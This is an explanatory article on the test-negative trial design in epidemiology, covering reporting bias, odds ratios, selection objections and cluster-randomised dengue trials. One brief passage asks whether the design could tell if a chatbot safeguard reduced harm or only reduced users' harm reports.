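# Measuring interventions from passively reported cases: the test-negative trial, and whether it could evaluate safeguards on deployed AI systems

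## Reported cases, true cases and randomised trials

A test-negative trial evaluates whether a health measure prevents a disease, using only patients who come to a clinic of their own accord. Researchers assign the measure at random, usually to whole districts. Clinic staff test everyone who arrives with symptoms the disease could cause, and the researchers compare the patients who have the disease with those who have a similar illness. This costs less than following thousands of healthy people for years to see who falls ill. However, the number of patients at a clinic depends both on how many people are ill and on how many of them decide to see a doctor.

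### Waiting for cases and looking for them

Health departments mostly learn about disease through passive surveillance, which means recording the cases that others report. *Surveillance*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, describes it as waiting for reports from doctors, laboratories and schools. Active surveillance means looking for cases in a defined population whether or not anyone reports them. For example, a field worker might visit the same households every week and test anyone with a fever. Passive surveillance is the most common method for vaccine-preventable diseases, according to *Enhancing Surveillance*, a manual chapter from the CDC, the US public health agency. Active surveillance usually needs more money and often runs only for a short time.

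Passive surveillance can miss many cases. *Malaria Morbidity in High and Seasonal Malaria Transmission Area of Burkina Faso* reports a study that followed some children actively and others passively, and found about twice as much clinical malaria in the actively followed group. Families of the missing cases may have gone to other clinics or traditional healers, or bought malaria drugs at the market. But missed cases may not explain the whole gap. The field workers kept urging parents to bring sick children in, so their home visits may have changed how readily parents sought care.

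Passive surveillance may also leave out the denominator, the number of people at risk. Ma, Milligan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ratio estimators of intervention effects on event rates in cluster randomized trials* that it may yield only a count of events per area, with neither that number nor a record of which residents had the events. Finding the number at risk can take a census or repeated household surveys, the expense that passive surveillance was meant to avoid.

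### Relative risk, efficacy and the odds ratio

The relative risk is the rate of the disease with the intervention divided by the rate without it. Efficacy is one minus the relative risk, as a percentage. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, works through the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The vaccinated group had 8 cases in 2,214 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), and the placebo group had 162 cases in 2,222. The relative risk is about 0.05, so the efficacy is 95%.

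That calculation needs denominators, which researchers who start from patients often don't have, so they use an odds ratio instead. Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. If 2 people in 1,000 fall ill without the intervention and 1 in 1,000 with it, the relative risk is 0.5 and the odds ratio is 0.4995. If the figures are 20% and 10%, the relative risk is still 0.5 but the odds ratio is 0.44, and reading it as a relative risk gives an efficacy of 56% instead of the true 50%. According to Torvaldsen and McIntyre (2002), in *Observational methods in epidemiologic assessment of vaccine effectiveness*, this error becomes a concern when more than about 10% of vaccinated people fall ill. In a test-negative trial,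 the odds in each arm are the number of patients who test positive divided by the number who test negative.

### What randomisation and blinding each do

People who choose to have a vaccine will differ from those who don't. They may be richer, more careful, or closer to a clinic. Randomisation replaces that choice with a draw, so the two groups are alike on average in everything that existed before the draw, including things nobody thought to measure, such as the habit of seeing a doctor.

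In a blinded (or "double-masked") trial, the control group gets a placebo, and neither the participants nor the staff know who got which, so this knowledge cannot affect what they do after randomisation. Halloran calls the individually randomised, double-masked trial the gold standard for vaccines before licensing. Without blinding, a mother who knows that her child had the real vaccine may sit out a fever at home, and a doctor who knows may not order a test. With blinding, a case in the vaccine group is as likely to be recorded as a case in the placebo group, provided the vaccine does not change how ill the patients feel.

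When an intervention doesn't suit individual assignment, a cluster-randomised trial can assign whole groups, such as villages, districts or medical practices. *Estimating the population direct effect in cluster randomized trials of targeted interventions* (Moore, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reasons for doing this: less leakage of the intervention into the control group, better adherence, lower cost and simpler administration. However, randomising a few dozen clusters balances the trial arms less reliably than randomising thousands of individuals. Clusters can differ by chance in case ascertainment, meaning how completely local clinics find and record cases, and researchers often have no practical way to measure it. The World Health Organization's pilot of a malaria vaccine had 158 clusters in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, but the hospital outcomes came from only 77 of them, served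 by 18 hospitals whose catchment populations were hard to define. Blinding a whole district is also harder, since residents tend to notice a local campaign.

### Three factors in every count

Every count of reported cases is the product of three quantities:

reported cases = number of people × harm rate × probability of a report

When people use something repeatedly, the amount of use replaces the number of people. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that a raw count of AI incidents mixes the same three factors together, and they separate them.

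The number of reported cases in the intervention arm divided by the number in the control arm is the product of three ratios between the arms: the ratios of people, harm rates and reporting probabilities. The ratio of harm rates is the relative risk, which the researchers want to estimate. The ratio of reporting probabilities is the relative ascertainment, which is how much more or less likely a case is to be recorded with the intervention than without it.

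Randomisation brings the ratio of people in the two arms close to one if the trial has enough clusters. Ma and colleagues found that, in trials with a large but realistic number of clusters, comparing the average number of events per cluster, without denominators, did about as well as comparing rates. Randomisation also evens out reporting probabilities at the start of the trial, but it cannot correct for a change in reporting caused by the intervention.

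To see when this matters, suppose that 1,000 people in the control arm and 500 in the intervention arm truly have the disease, so the true efficacy is 50%.

| Reporting, control arm | Reporting, intervention arm | Reports, control arm | Reports, intervention arm | Apparent efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 6% | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| 10% | 20% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

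Missing nine cases in ten does not bias the estimate as long as both arms miss the same share, but it does make the estimate less precise. If the counts vary only by chance, 100 reports against 50 give a 95% confidence interval for efficacy of roughly 30% to 64%, whereas the full 1,000 against 500 would have given 44% to 55%. A larger trial would restore the lost precision, but it would not remove the bias in the second row of the table, where the arms report different shares of their cases. More data would only make the researchers surer of the wrong answer. An intervention that prevents no cases but lowers reporting from 10% to 6% will appear to prevent 40% of them.

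Equal under-reporting is harmless only if the reports that do arrive are of real cases. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* shows algebraically that, in vaccine studies, the bias is exactly zero if the test never labels another illness as the target disease and misses the same proportion of real cases in both groups, however large that proportion is. False positives bias the estimate even when both arms have the same number of them. Adding 50 mistaken reports to each arm in the first row of the table raises the counts to 150 and 100, which lowers the apparent efficacy from 50% to 33%.

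Even a small difference in detection between vaccinated and unvaccinated people can bias the odds ratio. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated a test that caught 97.5% of cases among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated. The typical odds ratio came out 9% too high. It came out 4% too low when the two detection rates were swapped.

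Unequal reporting can distort the estimate much more in practice. Torvaldsen and McIntyre describe an investigation of a whooping cough outbreak in the United Kingdom in 1987. Doctors had notified only 31 of the 90 children who had the typical illness. The estimated effectiveness of the vaccine was 88% using notified cases alone, 75% using all the probable cases, and 68% using every child who had coughed in bouts for at least two weeks. The notified children were less likely to be vaccinated, and the investigator suspected that doctors were slower to diagnose whooping cough in a child they knew to be vaccinated. If 75% is right, vaccinated cases were only about half as likely to be notified as unvaccinated ones (a relative risk of 0.25 turned into 0.12). The further drop to 68% is weaker evidence of unequal reporting, because a looser definition also includes coughs that were never whooping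 cough, which lower the estimate by themselves.

The bias can also make a vaccine look less effective than it is. Torvaldsen and McIntyre note that people with good access to doctors may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to have their illnesses notified. So a researcher who suspects unequal reporting can't assume that the true effect is smaller than the measured one.

### The Germ Defence trial

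Germ Defence is a website that gives people tailored advice on avoiding infection at home by handwashing, ventilating rooms and keeping away from a sick relative. *Implementing Germ Defence digital behaviour change intervention via all primary care practices* (Ainsworth, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of the website across England's general practices during the Covid pandemic. In November 2020 the researchers emailed the 3,292 practices in the intervention arm and asked them to send a link to all their adult patients. The other 3,287 practices carried on as usual and got the same request four months later.

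The researchers did not recruit individual patients. Their outcome was the number of consultations for respiratory infections in the practices' own electronic records, which they analysed through a secure platform called OpenSAFELY. The platform covered 2,498 of the practices, with about 24 million registered patients. Over 17 weeks the intervention practices recorded 15.0 consultations per 1,000 patients and the control practices 14.8 (rate ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.06).

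This result probably arose because too few people saw the website. Only 16% of the practices that the emails reached produced ten or more clicks, whereas the team had planned on at least 25% taking part. Meanwhile, national radio, television and government web pages were publicising Germ Defence to everyone, including control patients. An earlier trial randomised 20,066 individual adults, and those with access to the website reported fewer infections than those without (0.84 against 1.09 on average). The later result is weak evidence against that finding.

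Even with better uptake, the advice could plausibly have changed whether infected people consulted, as well as whether people became infected. The researchers knew how many patients each practice had, but they counted only infections that led to a consultation. Someone who has just read about protecting a frail relative may take a cough more seriously and ring the practice, while someone else may now feel able to manage at home. Blinding would have been hard, because patients could see whether their doctor had sent them a text message. If the website had cut infections by a tenth and made infected people 11% more likely to consult, the two arms would have recorded almost the same number of consultations.

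There is direct evidence that a website can have this kind of effect. In *Primary care randomised controlled trial of a tailored interactive website*, Little, Stuart and colleagues (2016) randomised 3,044 adults to have access or no access to Internet Doctor, a site that advised on managing respiratory infections and when to seek help. According to a *Correction* (2017) to that paper, participants reported infections about equally often, in 27.8% of monthly reports with the website and 27.4% without. But they saw a doctor in 16.3% of episodes with the website and 20.0% without, while calls to a telephone advice line went up. A researcher who counted only visits would have concluded that the website prevented about 17% of infections.

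The size of the change in behaviour is uncertain, because participants knew which arm they were in and reported their own visits. The medical notes showed a much smaller difference. Among participants who had reported an infection, 13.0% of those with access to the website had a consultation on record, against 13.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Internet Doctor also told people whether they needed a doctor, which was not the purpose of Germ Defence, so Internet Doctor's effect on consulting may not carry over. Still, the consultation records could not have settled the matter for Germ Defence, because the trial had no test-negative comparison, meaning a count of patients who came with similar complaints but turned out to have something the website could not prevent.

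### Fewer reports of harm from an AI system

The same uncertainty arises when the reports concern an AI system. Suppose a company adds a safeguard against dangerous medical advice to its chatbot, consisting of a filter and a warning above any answer about drugs. Users send in 100 reports of such advice in the month before the change and 60 in the month after. The harm may have fallen by 40%. It may also not have fallen at all, if the share of harmed users who report it dropped from 10% to 6% because people who have seen a warning blame themselves for ignoring it and don't complain. Neither the company nor outsiders can tell from the reports alone which of these happened. The amount of use may have changed as well, which the company can check in its own records, though Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders seldom have such figures.

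## How test-negative patients correct for care-seeking

A second count of patients can separate how much disease there is from how readily people report it, if it depends on the same readiness to report but not on the intervention. For this, epidemiologists count the clinic's other patients, a comparison group they were using decades before anyone evaluated a flu vaccine this way.

### From hospital wards to flu vaccines

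A case-control study compares people who have a disease (the cases) with people who don't (the controls) to see how many in each group had some earlier exposure, such as smoking. The controls should show how common the exposure is in the population that produced the cases. This is hard to arrange when the cases come from a hospital, because nobody has a list of the people who would have gone there if they had fallen ill. Several of the first studies of smoking and lung cancer, in 1950, therefore used other hospital patients as controls. Vandenbroucke and Pearce, in *Test-negative designs*, place the test-negative design in the same family as these studies and stress the old caveat that the controls' illness must have no link to the exposure. One of the 1950 studies also compared its cases with patients from a chest ward, although smoking causes many chest diseases. Vandenbroucke and Pearce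 think the researchers were perhaps lucky to find a strong association anyway.

A 1980 study by Broome and colleagues is usually credited as the first test-negative evaluation of a vaccine. They had bacterial samples from patients with pneumococcal disease, 35 from vaccinated people and 392 from unvaccinated people, but did not know how many people in the population had been vaccinated. The vaccine covered only some strains, so they used infections with the other strains to estimate the relative sizes of the vaccinated and unvaccinated populations. Five years later the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen described the ideal control group in general terms. Its members have a "phenocopy" of the disease, a condition that looks the same until the final diagnosis and brings people to the doctor in the same way, but arises independently of the exposure.

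Influenza suits this method well. The vaccine changes as the viruses do, so health departments need a new estimate every year, and doctors already swab patients for routine surveillance. The design had become the preferred method for observational estimates before anyone had formally developed its basis. Jackson and Nelson (2013) set out to do so in *The test-negative design for estimating influenza vaccine effectiveness*. In their version, everyone who seeks care for an acute respiratory illness has a flu test, and the researchers compare the odds of vaccination between those who test positive and those who test negative. The CDC still uses this design. According to the method quoted in a blog post, *cdc update* (2026), the agency's estimates for the 2025–26 season compared patients with and without a positive flu test among people receiving care for acute respiratory illness.

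### The cancellation

In the earlier example, the reporting rate was 10% in the control arm and 6% in the intervention arm. The clinics therefore saw 100 cases from the control arm and 30 from the intervention arm, which made the efficacy appear to be 70% instead of 50%.

Now let each arm also have 4,000 fevers from other causes, which the intervention does not affect. If these patients come forward at the same rates as the others, the clinics see 400 of them in the control arm and 240 in the intervention arm. Dividing one ratio by the other gives

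(30 / 100) ÷ (240 / 400) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5

which is the true relative risk. The same correction works for the other two reporting rates in the earlier example.

| Reporting, control and intervention | Test-positives | Test-negatives | Efficacy from positives alone | Efficacy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 100 and 50 | 400 and 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 6% | 100 and 30 | 400 and 240 | 70% | 50% |
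| 10% and 20% | 100 and 100 | 400 and 800 | 0% | 50% |

The general reason is short. For test-negatives, the ratio of harm rates between the arms equals one, because the intervention does not change how often their illnesses occur. That leaves two factors instead of three:

ratio of test-positives = people × relative risk × relative ascertainment

ratio of test-negatives = people × relative ascertainment

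Dividing the first line by the second gives the relative risk. The number of people cancels along with the reporting, so the researchers don't need a census. The result is also the odds ratio, since (30/240) ÷ (100/400) is the same calculation in a different order. *Test-Negative Design Reduces Confounding by Healthcare-Seeking Attitude in Case-Control Studies* (Ozasa and Fukushima, 2019) works through the same cancellation for observational studies, with vaccinated and unvaccinated people instead of the two arms.

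This odds ratio does not require the disease to be rare, unlike one that compares people who fell ill with people who stayed healthy. The test-negatives represent everyone at risk, not just those who escaped the disease. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, 20% get the disease without the intervention and 10% with it, and 5% in both arms get another fever. There are then 200 test-positives without the intervention, 100 with it, and 50 test-negatives in each arm, so the odds ratio is exactly 0.5, the same as the ratio of the risks. Researchers can lose this property by dropping every test-negative who also tests positive at another time. If the two illnesses are independent, this leaves 40 test-negatives without the intervention and 45 with it, and the odds ratio falls to 0.44. *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* (Yu and Jewell, 2025) therefore lists "unfiltered" sampling of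 test-negatives among the design's requirements.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the second ratio also varies by chance. Without it, the 100 and 30 reports give a 95% confidence interval for efficacy of about 55% to 80%, which excludes the true value. Correcting with the 400 and 240 test-negatives gives an interval of about 22% to 68%. Most of the uncertainty still comes from the 30 test-positives, so collecting more test-negatives would not narrow the interval much.

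### Two assumptions, and an alternative pair

*Randomization Inference for Cluster-Randomized Test-Negative Designs with Application to Dengue Studies* (Wang, Dufault and colleagues, 2022) formally states the assumptions that the cancellation requires in a trial that randomises areas. The first is that the intervention has no effect on the test-negative condition, so each area would have the same total number of these illnesses with or without the intervention. This makes the test-negative condition a negative control outcome, which the intervention cannot affect but which clinics record by the same process as the disease under study.

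Their second assumption is that any change the intervention makes to the share of patients who seek care multiplies that share by the same factor for both conditions. The shares themselves can differ. If 10% of dengue patients and 20% of people with other fevers normally go to a clinic, and the intervention lowers these shares to 6% and 12%, both are multiplied by 0.6 and the correction is exact. If the intervention instead lowered both shares by four percentage points, to 6% and 16%, the clinics would see 800 test-negatives without the intervention and 640 with it, and the estimated efficacy would be 62.5% instead of the true 50%.

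The alternative pair of assumptions, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier work including Jackson and Nelson's, concerns a different group, the people who would seek care if they had the symptoms, whether or not they ever fall ill. The first assumption is that the test-negative condition is equally common among these people with and without the intervention. The second is that the intervention's relative effect among them equals its relative effect in the whole population.

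The first pair of assumptions is about all the illnesses in an area and how many of the patients seek care, while the second is about care-seekers and then extends the result to everyone else. Relative ascertainment compares the proportions of sick people who seek care under the first pair, but the numbers of potential care-seekers in the area, including healthy ones, under the second. Both pairs lead to the same two equations, and Wang and colleagues' methods for estimating the effect work under either.

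### Why the symptoms must be similar

Care-seeking is likely to change by the same factor for two illnesses if patients cannot tell them apart. Someone with a fever and a rash may have dengue or something else. If they hear that their district has a new protection against dengue and decide to wait a few days before seeking care, they base that decision on their symptoms and the news, before any laboratory result. Wang and colleagues describe such patients as "blinded" to their disease status, even though the patients know which trial arm they live in.

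Their counter-example is a broken leg. A dengue programme doesn't prevent fractures, so broken legs satisfy the first assumption, but people with broken legs will go to a clinic whether or not they have heard of the programme. If the clinics in the running example used 400 fractures in each arm as their test-negatives, the calculation would be 0.30 ÷ 1, and the apparent efficacy would be 70% again. Similarly, Ozasa and Fukushima point out that the tendency to seek care depends on the illness, so a researcher who uses ordinary hospital controls with a mixture of unrelated illnesses in an observational study cannot predict even the direction of the bias.

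Conditions that look alike often share causes, which can bias the comparison. A test-negative study of blood clots in the leg found no association with long-haul flights, although many other studies had found one. Vandenbroucke and Pearce suggest that long flights also make legs swell without a clot, so doctors refer these people for a scan and the controls end up having flown about as much as the cases. They add that researchers who use the design usually make little effort to learn what their test-negative patients had. In a dengue trial, the obvious concern is that the intervention may also prevent other mosquito-borne infections, such as Zika and chikungunya. If it prevented a tenth of the other fevers as well as half of the dengue, the relative risk would be 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56, and the estimated efficacy would drop from 50% to 44%.

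Yu and Jewell point out that patients who know of close contact with an infected person also have a clue to their likely status, and that many people had Covid tests because of a contact or a planned journey, without any symptoms. Mixing people tested for these reasons with patients who sought care for symptoms changes what the study measures. A vaccine might halve the risk of infection and also halve the chance that an infected person becomes ill enough to see a doctor. Patients who come with symptoms would then show a relative risk of 0.25, while contacts tested regardless of symptoms would show 0.5. If a study pooled the two groups, its estimate would depend on how many of each it included.

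Doctors can also undo the similarity by choosing whom to test. Ozasa and Fukushima criticise Japanese flu studies that drew on databases of tests ordered in routine care. If doctors test mainly severe cases, and vaccinated people have milder flu, the cases in the database will include too many unvaccinated people and the vaccine will look more effective than it is. They recommend defining the symptoms in advance and testing every patient who has them, or a random sample. The timing of enrolment matters too, because people who had another illness before the flu season began were not at risk of flu. *Effectiveness of the Cell-Based Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine*, a Korean study of the 2024–25 season, enrolled children only during the national flu alert and within seven days of their first symptoms.

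### The objection from selection

In a 2016 commentary with the title *Beware the Test-Negative Design*, Westreich and Hudgens warned that studying only people who seek care can itself create a bias. The mechanism is easiest to see with a vaccine that does nothing. Imagine 1,000 cases of flu and 1,000 of another respiratory illness among careful people, 80% of whom have had the vaccine, and the same numbers among everyone else, of whom only 20% have. Careful people always see a doctor. The others go only when they are very ill, which happens in 40% of flu cases and 10% of the other illness. The clinic then sees these patients:

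| | Flu, vaccinated | Flu, unvaccinated | Other illness, vaccinated | Other illness, unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 320 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 880 | 520 | 820 | 280 |

The odds ratio is (880/820) ÷ (520/280), or 0.58, so a useless vaccine appears to prevent 42% of flu. This happens because the less careful patients are rarely vaccinated and, when they do seek care, mostly have flu.

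*Theoretical Basis of the Test-Negative Study Design* (Sullivan, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cowling, 2016) addresses the same problem, using causal diagrams to trace where bias can enter. Studying only clinic patients reduces confounding by care-seeking but doesn't necessarily remove it. If care-seeking were all-or-nothing, the study would include only people who seek care, and the confounding would disappear. But clinic patients differ in how readily they see a doctor, and those who go more readily are more likely to be vaccinated.

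Vandenbroucke and Pearce reply that differences in how readily people seek care do not bias the estimate unless the average level or range of care-seeking differs between test-positives and test-negatives. A stoical person stays at home with either mild flu or a mild cold. The example supports them, since the odds ratio would be exactly one if 40% of both illnesses were severe. But this condition depends on the two illnesses, and it can fail whenever one of them tends to make people sicker. Researchers can use the reply to decide where to look for the bias, but it gives them no reason to assume the bias is absent.

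Researchers can reduce the difference by enrolling only patients who meet a fixed definition of the illness. Sullivan, Khvorov and colleagues recommend this in *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies* (2023), because cases and non-cases are then more likely to come from the same source population. In the example above, counting only severe illnesses would remove the bias completely, because everyone who has one sees a doctor.

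Westreich and Hudgens also objected that these are not true case-control studies, because researchers do not draw the controls at random from the population. Halloran likewise distinguishes the design from the classical case-control study. This matters less than the selection problem, because random sampling is only one way to find controls whose exposure matches that of the source population, and hospital studies have long tried to achieve the match by other means. Liu, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference via Propensity Scores for Case–Control Studies*, call the condition "control exchangeability", meaning that among people with the same measured characteristics, the controls must be as likely to have had the exposure as the population is. Researchers have to defend this assumption for each study.

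### Care-seekers and everyone else

Even without any of these biases, a study measures an intervention's effect only among people who come to a clinic. To apply the result to the whole source population, Jackson and Nelson assume, among other things, that the vaccine works equally well whatever a person's care-seeking habits. This could be false, because care-seekers may be older or richer than their neighbours, or live nearer to the town where a mosquito programme is most thorough.

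Suppose an area would have 1,000 cases of dengue without an intervention, 100 of them in people who would see a doctor. The intervention prevents 60% of cases among those people and 40% among everyone else. Clinics then count 40 cases instead of 100, while the number of test-negative patients stays the same, so the estimated efficacy is 60%. Across the whole area, however, cases fall from 1,000 to 580, a reduction of only 42%.

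Wang and colleagues state this extra condition explicitly in their alternative pair of assumptions. Their main pair also contains it, in a less obvious form. This example violates the second assumption because the share of dengue patients who seek care drops from 10% to about 7% (40 of 580) while the share for other fevers stays the same, even though nobody has changed their habits.

A vaccine that makes the disease milder creates a similar gap. Fewer of the vaccinated people who still fall ill need a doctor, so the estimate for illness that leads to a visit can be correct and still exaggerate how much illness the vaccine prevents overall. *On the bias of estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness from test-negative studies* treats these as two separate targets, since people who are ill at home are also a public health burden. A hospital planner may find the estimate for illness that leads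 to a visit more useful.

### What randomisation adds

If the people in the useless-vaccine table were randomised, each arm would get half of the careful people and half of everyone else. The clinics would then see 700 vaccinated and 700 unvaccinated patients with flu, and 550 vaccinated and 550 unvaccinated patients with the other illness. The odds ratio would be one, even though flu would still be severe more often than the other illness. So the form of the selection objection that applies to observational studies mostly doesn't apply to a randomised trial with enough clusters.

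Randomisation also makes it possible to estimate a change in reporting from the test-negatives alone. In an observational study, the ratio of vaccinated to unvaccinated test-negatives depends mostly on how many people had the vaccine. In a trial with two arms of equal size, both should have about the same number of other fevers, so 240 test-negatives in the intervention arm, against 400 in the control arm, is direct evidence that reporting in the intervention arm has dropped to about 0.6 of its usual level. With only a few dozen clusters, chance differences between districts could account for part of such a gap.

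People can still change their behaviour once they know the result of the draw. Studies of the design in observational data treat care-seeking as a habit that exists before vaccination, but Wang and colleagues allow for the intervention itself to change it. The test-negatives correct for this if care-seeking changes by the same proportion for dengue and for other fevers. But a resident who has had dengue before, or whose neighbour has just been diagnosed with it, may correctly guess that a fever is dengue and be the first to decide that it no longer needs a doctor. The test-negatives would not reveal this, because they show only how people with other fevers behaved. The change may also be the same for both illnesses within every district but larger in some districts than in others, in which case the bias depends on how the researchers combine the districts' counts.

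## Estimating the effect when whole areas are randomised

Researchers who evaluate mosquito control have to compare whole districts, because protecting one household from mosquitoes also affects the house next door. Much of the statistical work on this problem began with one measure, the release of *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes that carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to transmit dengue. The released mosquitoes breed with wild ones and the bacterium spreads through the local mosquito population, so everyone in the neighbourhood gets the same treatment.

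Few residents catch dengue in any one year, so a cluster-randomised trial that follows them often needs thousands of participants. Anders, Cutcher and colleagues (2018), in *Cluster Randomized Test-Negative Design (CR-TND) Trials*, suggest that this partly explains why so few trials of mosquito control had measured disease. They proposed randomising areas as usual but recruiting patients at clinics, using the test-negative design. As far as they knew, a trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, would be the first to do this. Its protocol, *The AWED trial (Applying Wolbachia to Eliminate Dengue)*, describes 24 adjoining clusters of roughly equal area and population, half assigned to mosquito releases and half to no releases, without blinding.

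Many of the other fevers are infectious and come in local outbreaks, so with only 24 clusters, a few outbreaks in the same arm could distort the test-negative counts. Anders and colleagues therefore suggest constrained randomisation, in which researchers generate many possible assignments, discard those where the arms' past counts differ too much, and draw one of the rest. In simulations with 20 to 100 clusters, the odds ratios for an intervention with no effect scattered less around one, even with few clusters, when the assignment had to balance both dengue and other fevers to within 10%. However, the simulated trials had the same disease rates as the baseline period, whereas real outbreaks move around a city from year to year.

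### Two counts per cluster

By the end of the trial, the researchers know whether each cluster received the intervention, and how many of its patients tested positive and how many negative. They don't know how many people were at risk, how many fell ill and stayed at home, or how many healthy residents would have gone to a clinic if they had developed a fever.

Wang and colleagues describe each cluster by two possible pairs of counts, one that it would produce with the intervention and one without. The researchers only ever see one of these pairs. If Y is a cluster's number of test-positives and Z its number of test-negatives, the assumptions in the previous section imply that

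Y with the intervention = λ × c × Y without it

Z with the intervention = c × Z without it

Here λ is the relative risk, which Wang and colleagues assume is the same in every cluster, and c is the cluster's relative ascertainment, which can differ between clusters. Any variation in c matters a great deal for the choice of estimator.

### Case counts alone and the pooled odds ratio

The simplest estimate ignores the test-negatives:

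case-only estimate of λ = total Y in treated clusters ÷ total Y in untreated clusters

Dufault and Jewell (2020), in *Analysis of counts for cluster randomized trials*, examined how well this works when nobody knows the populations. Dividing the estimate by the same ratio for the test-negatives gives the pooled odds ratio, which is the correction from the previous section applied to the arms' totals:

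pooled odds ratio = (total Y, treated ÷ total Y, untreated) ÷ (total Z, treated ÷ total Z, untreated)

Dufault and Jewell compared estimates from cases alone with estimates that included the test-negatives, using simulated trials with 1,000 dengue patients and 4,000 patients with other fevers, spread over 24 clusters according to historical records. When reporting did not change, the two methods did about equally well. The case-only estimates got worse even when reporting in the intervention arm fell by 5%. With the test-negatives included, the 95% confidence intervals still contained the true relative risk about 90% of the time when reporting fell by half.

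With so few clusters, a test that finds no significant change in reporting is weak grounds for using the case counts alone. Dufault and Jewell's test, which compares the test-negative totals of the two arms, detected a halving of reporting in 69% of simulated trials but a 15% drop in only 4%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate of about 6%. The protocol of a *Wolbachia* trial in Singapore, *Assessing the efficacy of male Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments to reduce dengue incidence*, makes both a test-negative estimate and a count of reported cases primary endpoints, so the researchers don't have to choose between them.

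The test-negative totals are also ambiguous. Anders and colleagues recommend publishing the ratio of test-negative illness between the arms, which should be close to one if the intervention has no effect on the other fevers. Dufault and Jewell use the same ratio to estimate relative ascertainment. So a ratio of 0.6 could mean that reporting fell by 40% or that the intervention prevented 40% of the other fevers, and the counts can't distinguish the two.

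### Repeating the draw on paper

Patients from one cluster share the same mosquitoes and outbreaks, so an analysis that treats 5,000 patients as independent observations will give a confidence interval that is much too narrow. Jewell, Dufault and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of cluster-randomized test-negative designs*, base their inference on the assignment of clusters, which is the only part of the trial that the researchers know to be random.

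If the intervention had no effect on disease or reporting, each cluster would have produced the same counts in either arm. The researchers can therefore calculate the estimate they would have obtained under any other assignment by keeping the counts fixed and reassigning the "treated" and "untreated" labels. The p-value is the share of all possible assignments that give an estimate at least as far from "no effect" as the real one. With 24 clusters, 12 of them treated, there are 2,704,156 possible assignments, but a random sample is usually enough. If the trial used constrained randomisation, only the assignments that its constraints allowed should count.

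This test doesn't require any assumption about how dengue varies between clusters, but the number of possible assignments limits how small its p-value can be. Four clusters split evenly between the two arms have only six possible assignments, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/6. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least eight clusters, which have 70 possible assignments.

Researchers can get a confidence interval from the same procedure. To check whether a relative risk of 0.4 is compatible with the data, they divide the test-positive counts in the treated clusters by 0.4. If 0.4 is right, this undoes the effect, and the test should find no difference between the arms. The interval contains every relative risk that the test does not reject. Many analyses replace the full list of assignments with a normal approximation, which is quicker but less reliable when there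 are few clusters.

### When reporting changes more in some clusters

The pooled odds ratio works well if the intervention changes reporting by the same factor everywhere. In a constructed example where the factor varies, two of four clusters receive an intervention that has no effect on disease. Without it, clusters 1 and 2 would each have 80 test-positives and 100 test-negatives, and clusters 3 and 4 would each have 20 test-positives and 100 test-negatives. Treatment would leave reporting unchanged in clusters 1 and 2 but cut it to a fifth in clusters 3 and 4, leaving each of those with 4 test-positives and 20 test-negatives.

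There are six ways to choose the two treated clusters, and four of them include one cluster of each kind. The table gives the totals as test-positives/test-negatives. It uses natural logarithms, which put a doubling (0.69) and a halving (−0.69) equally far from zero.

| Treated clusters | Treated total | Untreated total | Pooled odds ratio | Its log | Log-contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 160/200 | 40/200 | 4.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
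| 3 and 4 | 8/40 | 160/200 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| One of each (four ways) | 84/120 | 100/200 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Average over all six | | | | 0.22 | 0 |

The average log of the pooled odds ratio is 0.22, which corresponds to a 25% increase in disease. It should be zero, because the intervention has no effect. The error comes from the four mixed assignments. In the untreated arm, the two kinds of cluster contribute equally, and the combined odds are 100/200, or 0.5. In the treated arm, the low-dengue cluster has lost most of its patients, so most of the total comes from the high-dengue cluster and the odds rise to 0.7. The correction for reporting is exact within each cluster, but it fails when the clusters' counts are added together before dividing.

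A larger trial would not help. With thousands of clusters of these two kinds, almost every randomisation would treat about equal numbers of each kind, and the odds ratio would converge to 1.4.

The bias can also make a useless intervention look effective. If the high-dengue clusters lost four-fifths of their reports, perhaps because their residents had been the most worried and were now the most reassured, the mixed assignments would give an odds ratio of 0.6. The average log odds ratio over all six assignments would be −0.34, as if the intervention had prevented 29% of cases. In the original example, case counts alone are more biased than the pooled odds ratio, with an average log ratio of −0.38, or an apparent efficacy of 32%. Wang and colleagues show more generally that the bias of the pooled odds ratio can be large when relative ascertainment is strongly correlated with the clusters'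 usual ratio of test-positives to test-negatives.

### The log-contrast

Wang and colleagues' solution is to divide first and combine afterwards. For each cluster they calculate

L = log Y − log Z

Since the intervention multiplies both Y and Z by c, the change in reporting cancels inside the cluster, whatever its size, and L with the intervention equals log λ plus L without it. The log-contrast estimator is then a difference between two averages:

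estimate of log λ = average L in treated clusters − average L in untreated clusters

In the example, L is −0.22 in clusters 1 and 2 and −1.61 in clusters 3 and 4, with or without treatment. The mixed assignments give an estimate of exactly zero, and the errors from the two lopsided assignments cancel out. The estimator is unbiased because its errors average to zero over all possible assignments, but a real trial with these four clusters would still have a one-in-three chance of being wrong by a factor of four.

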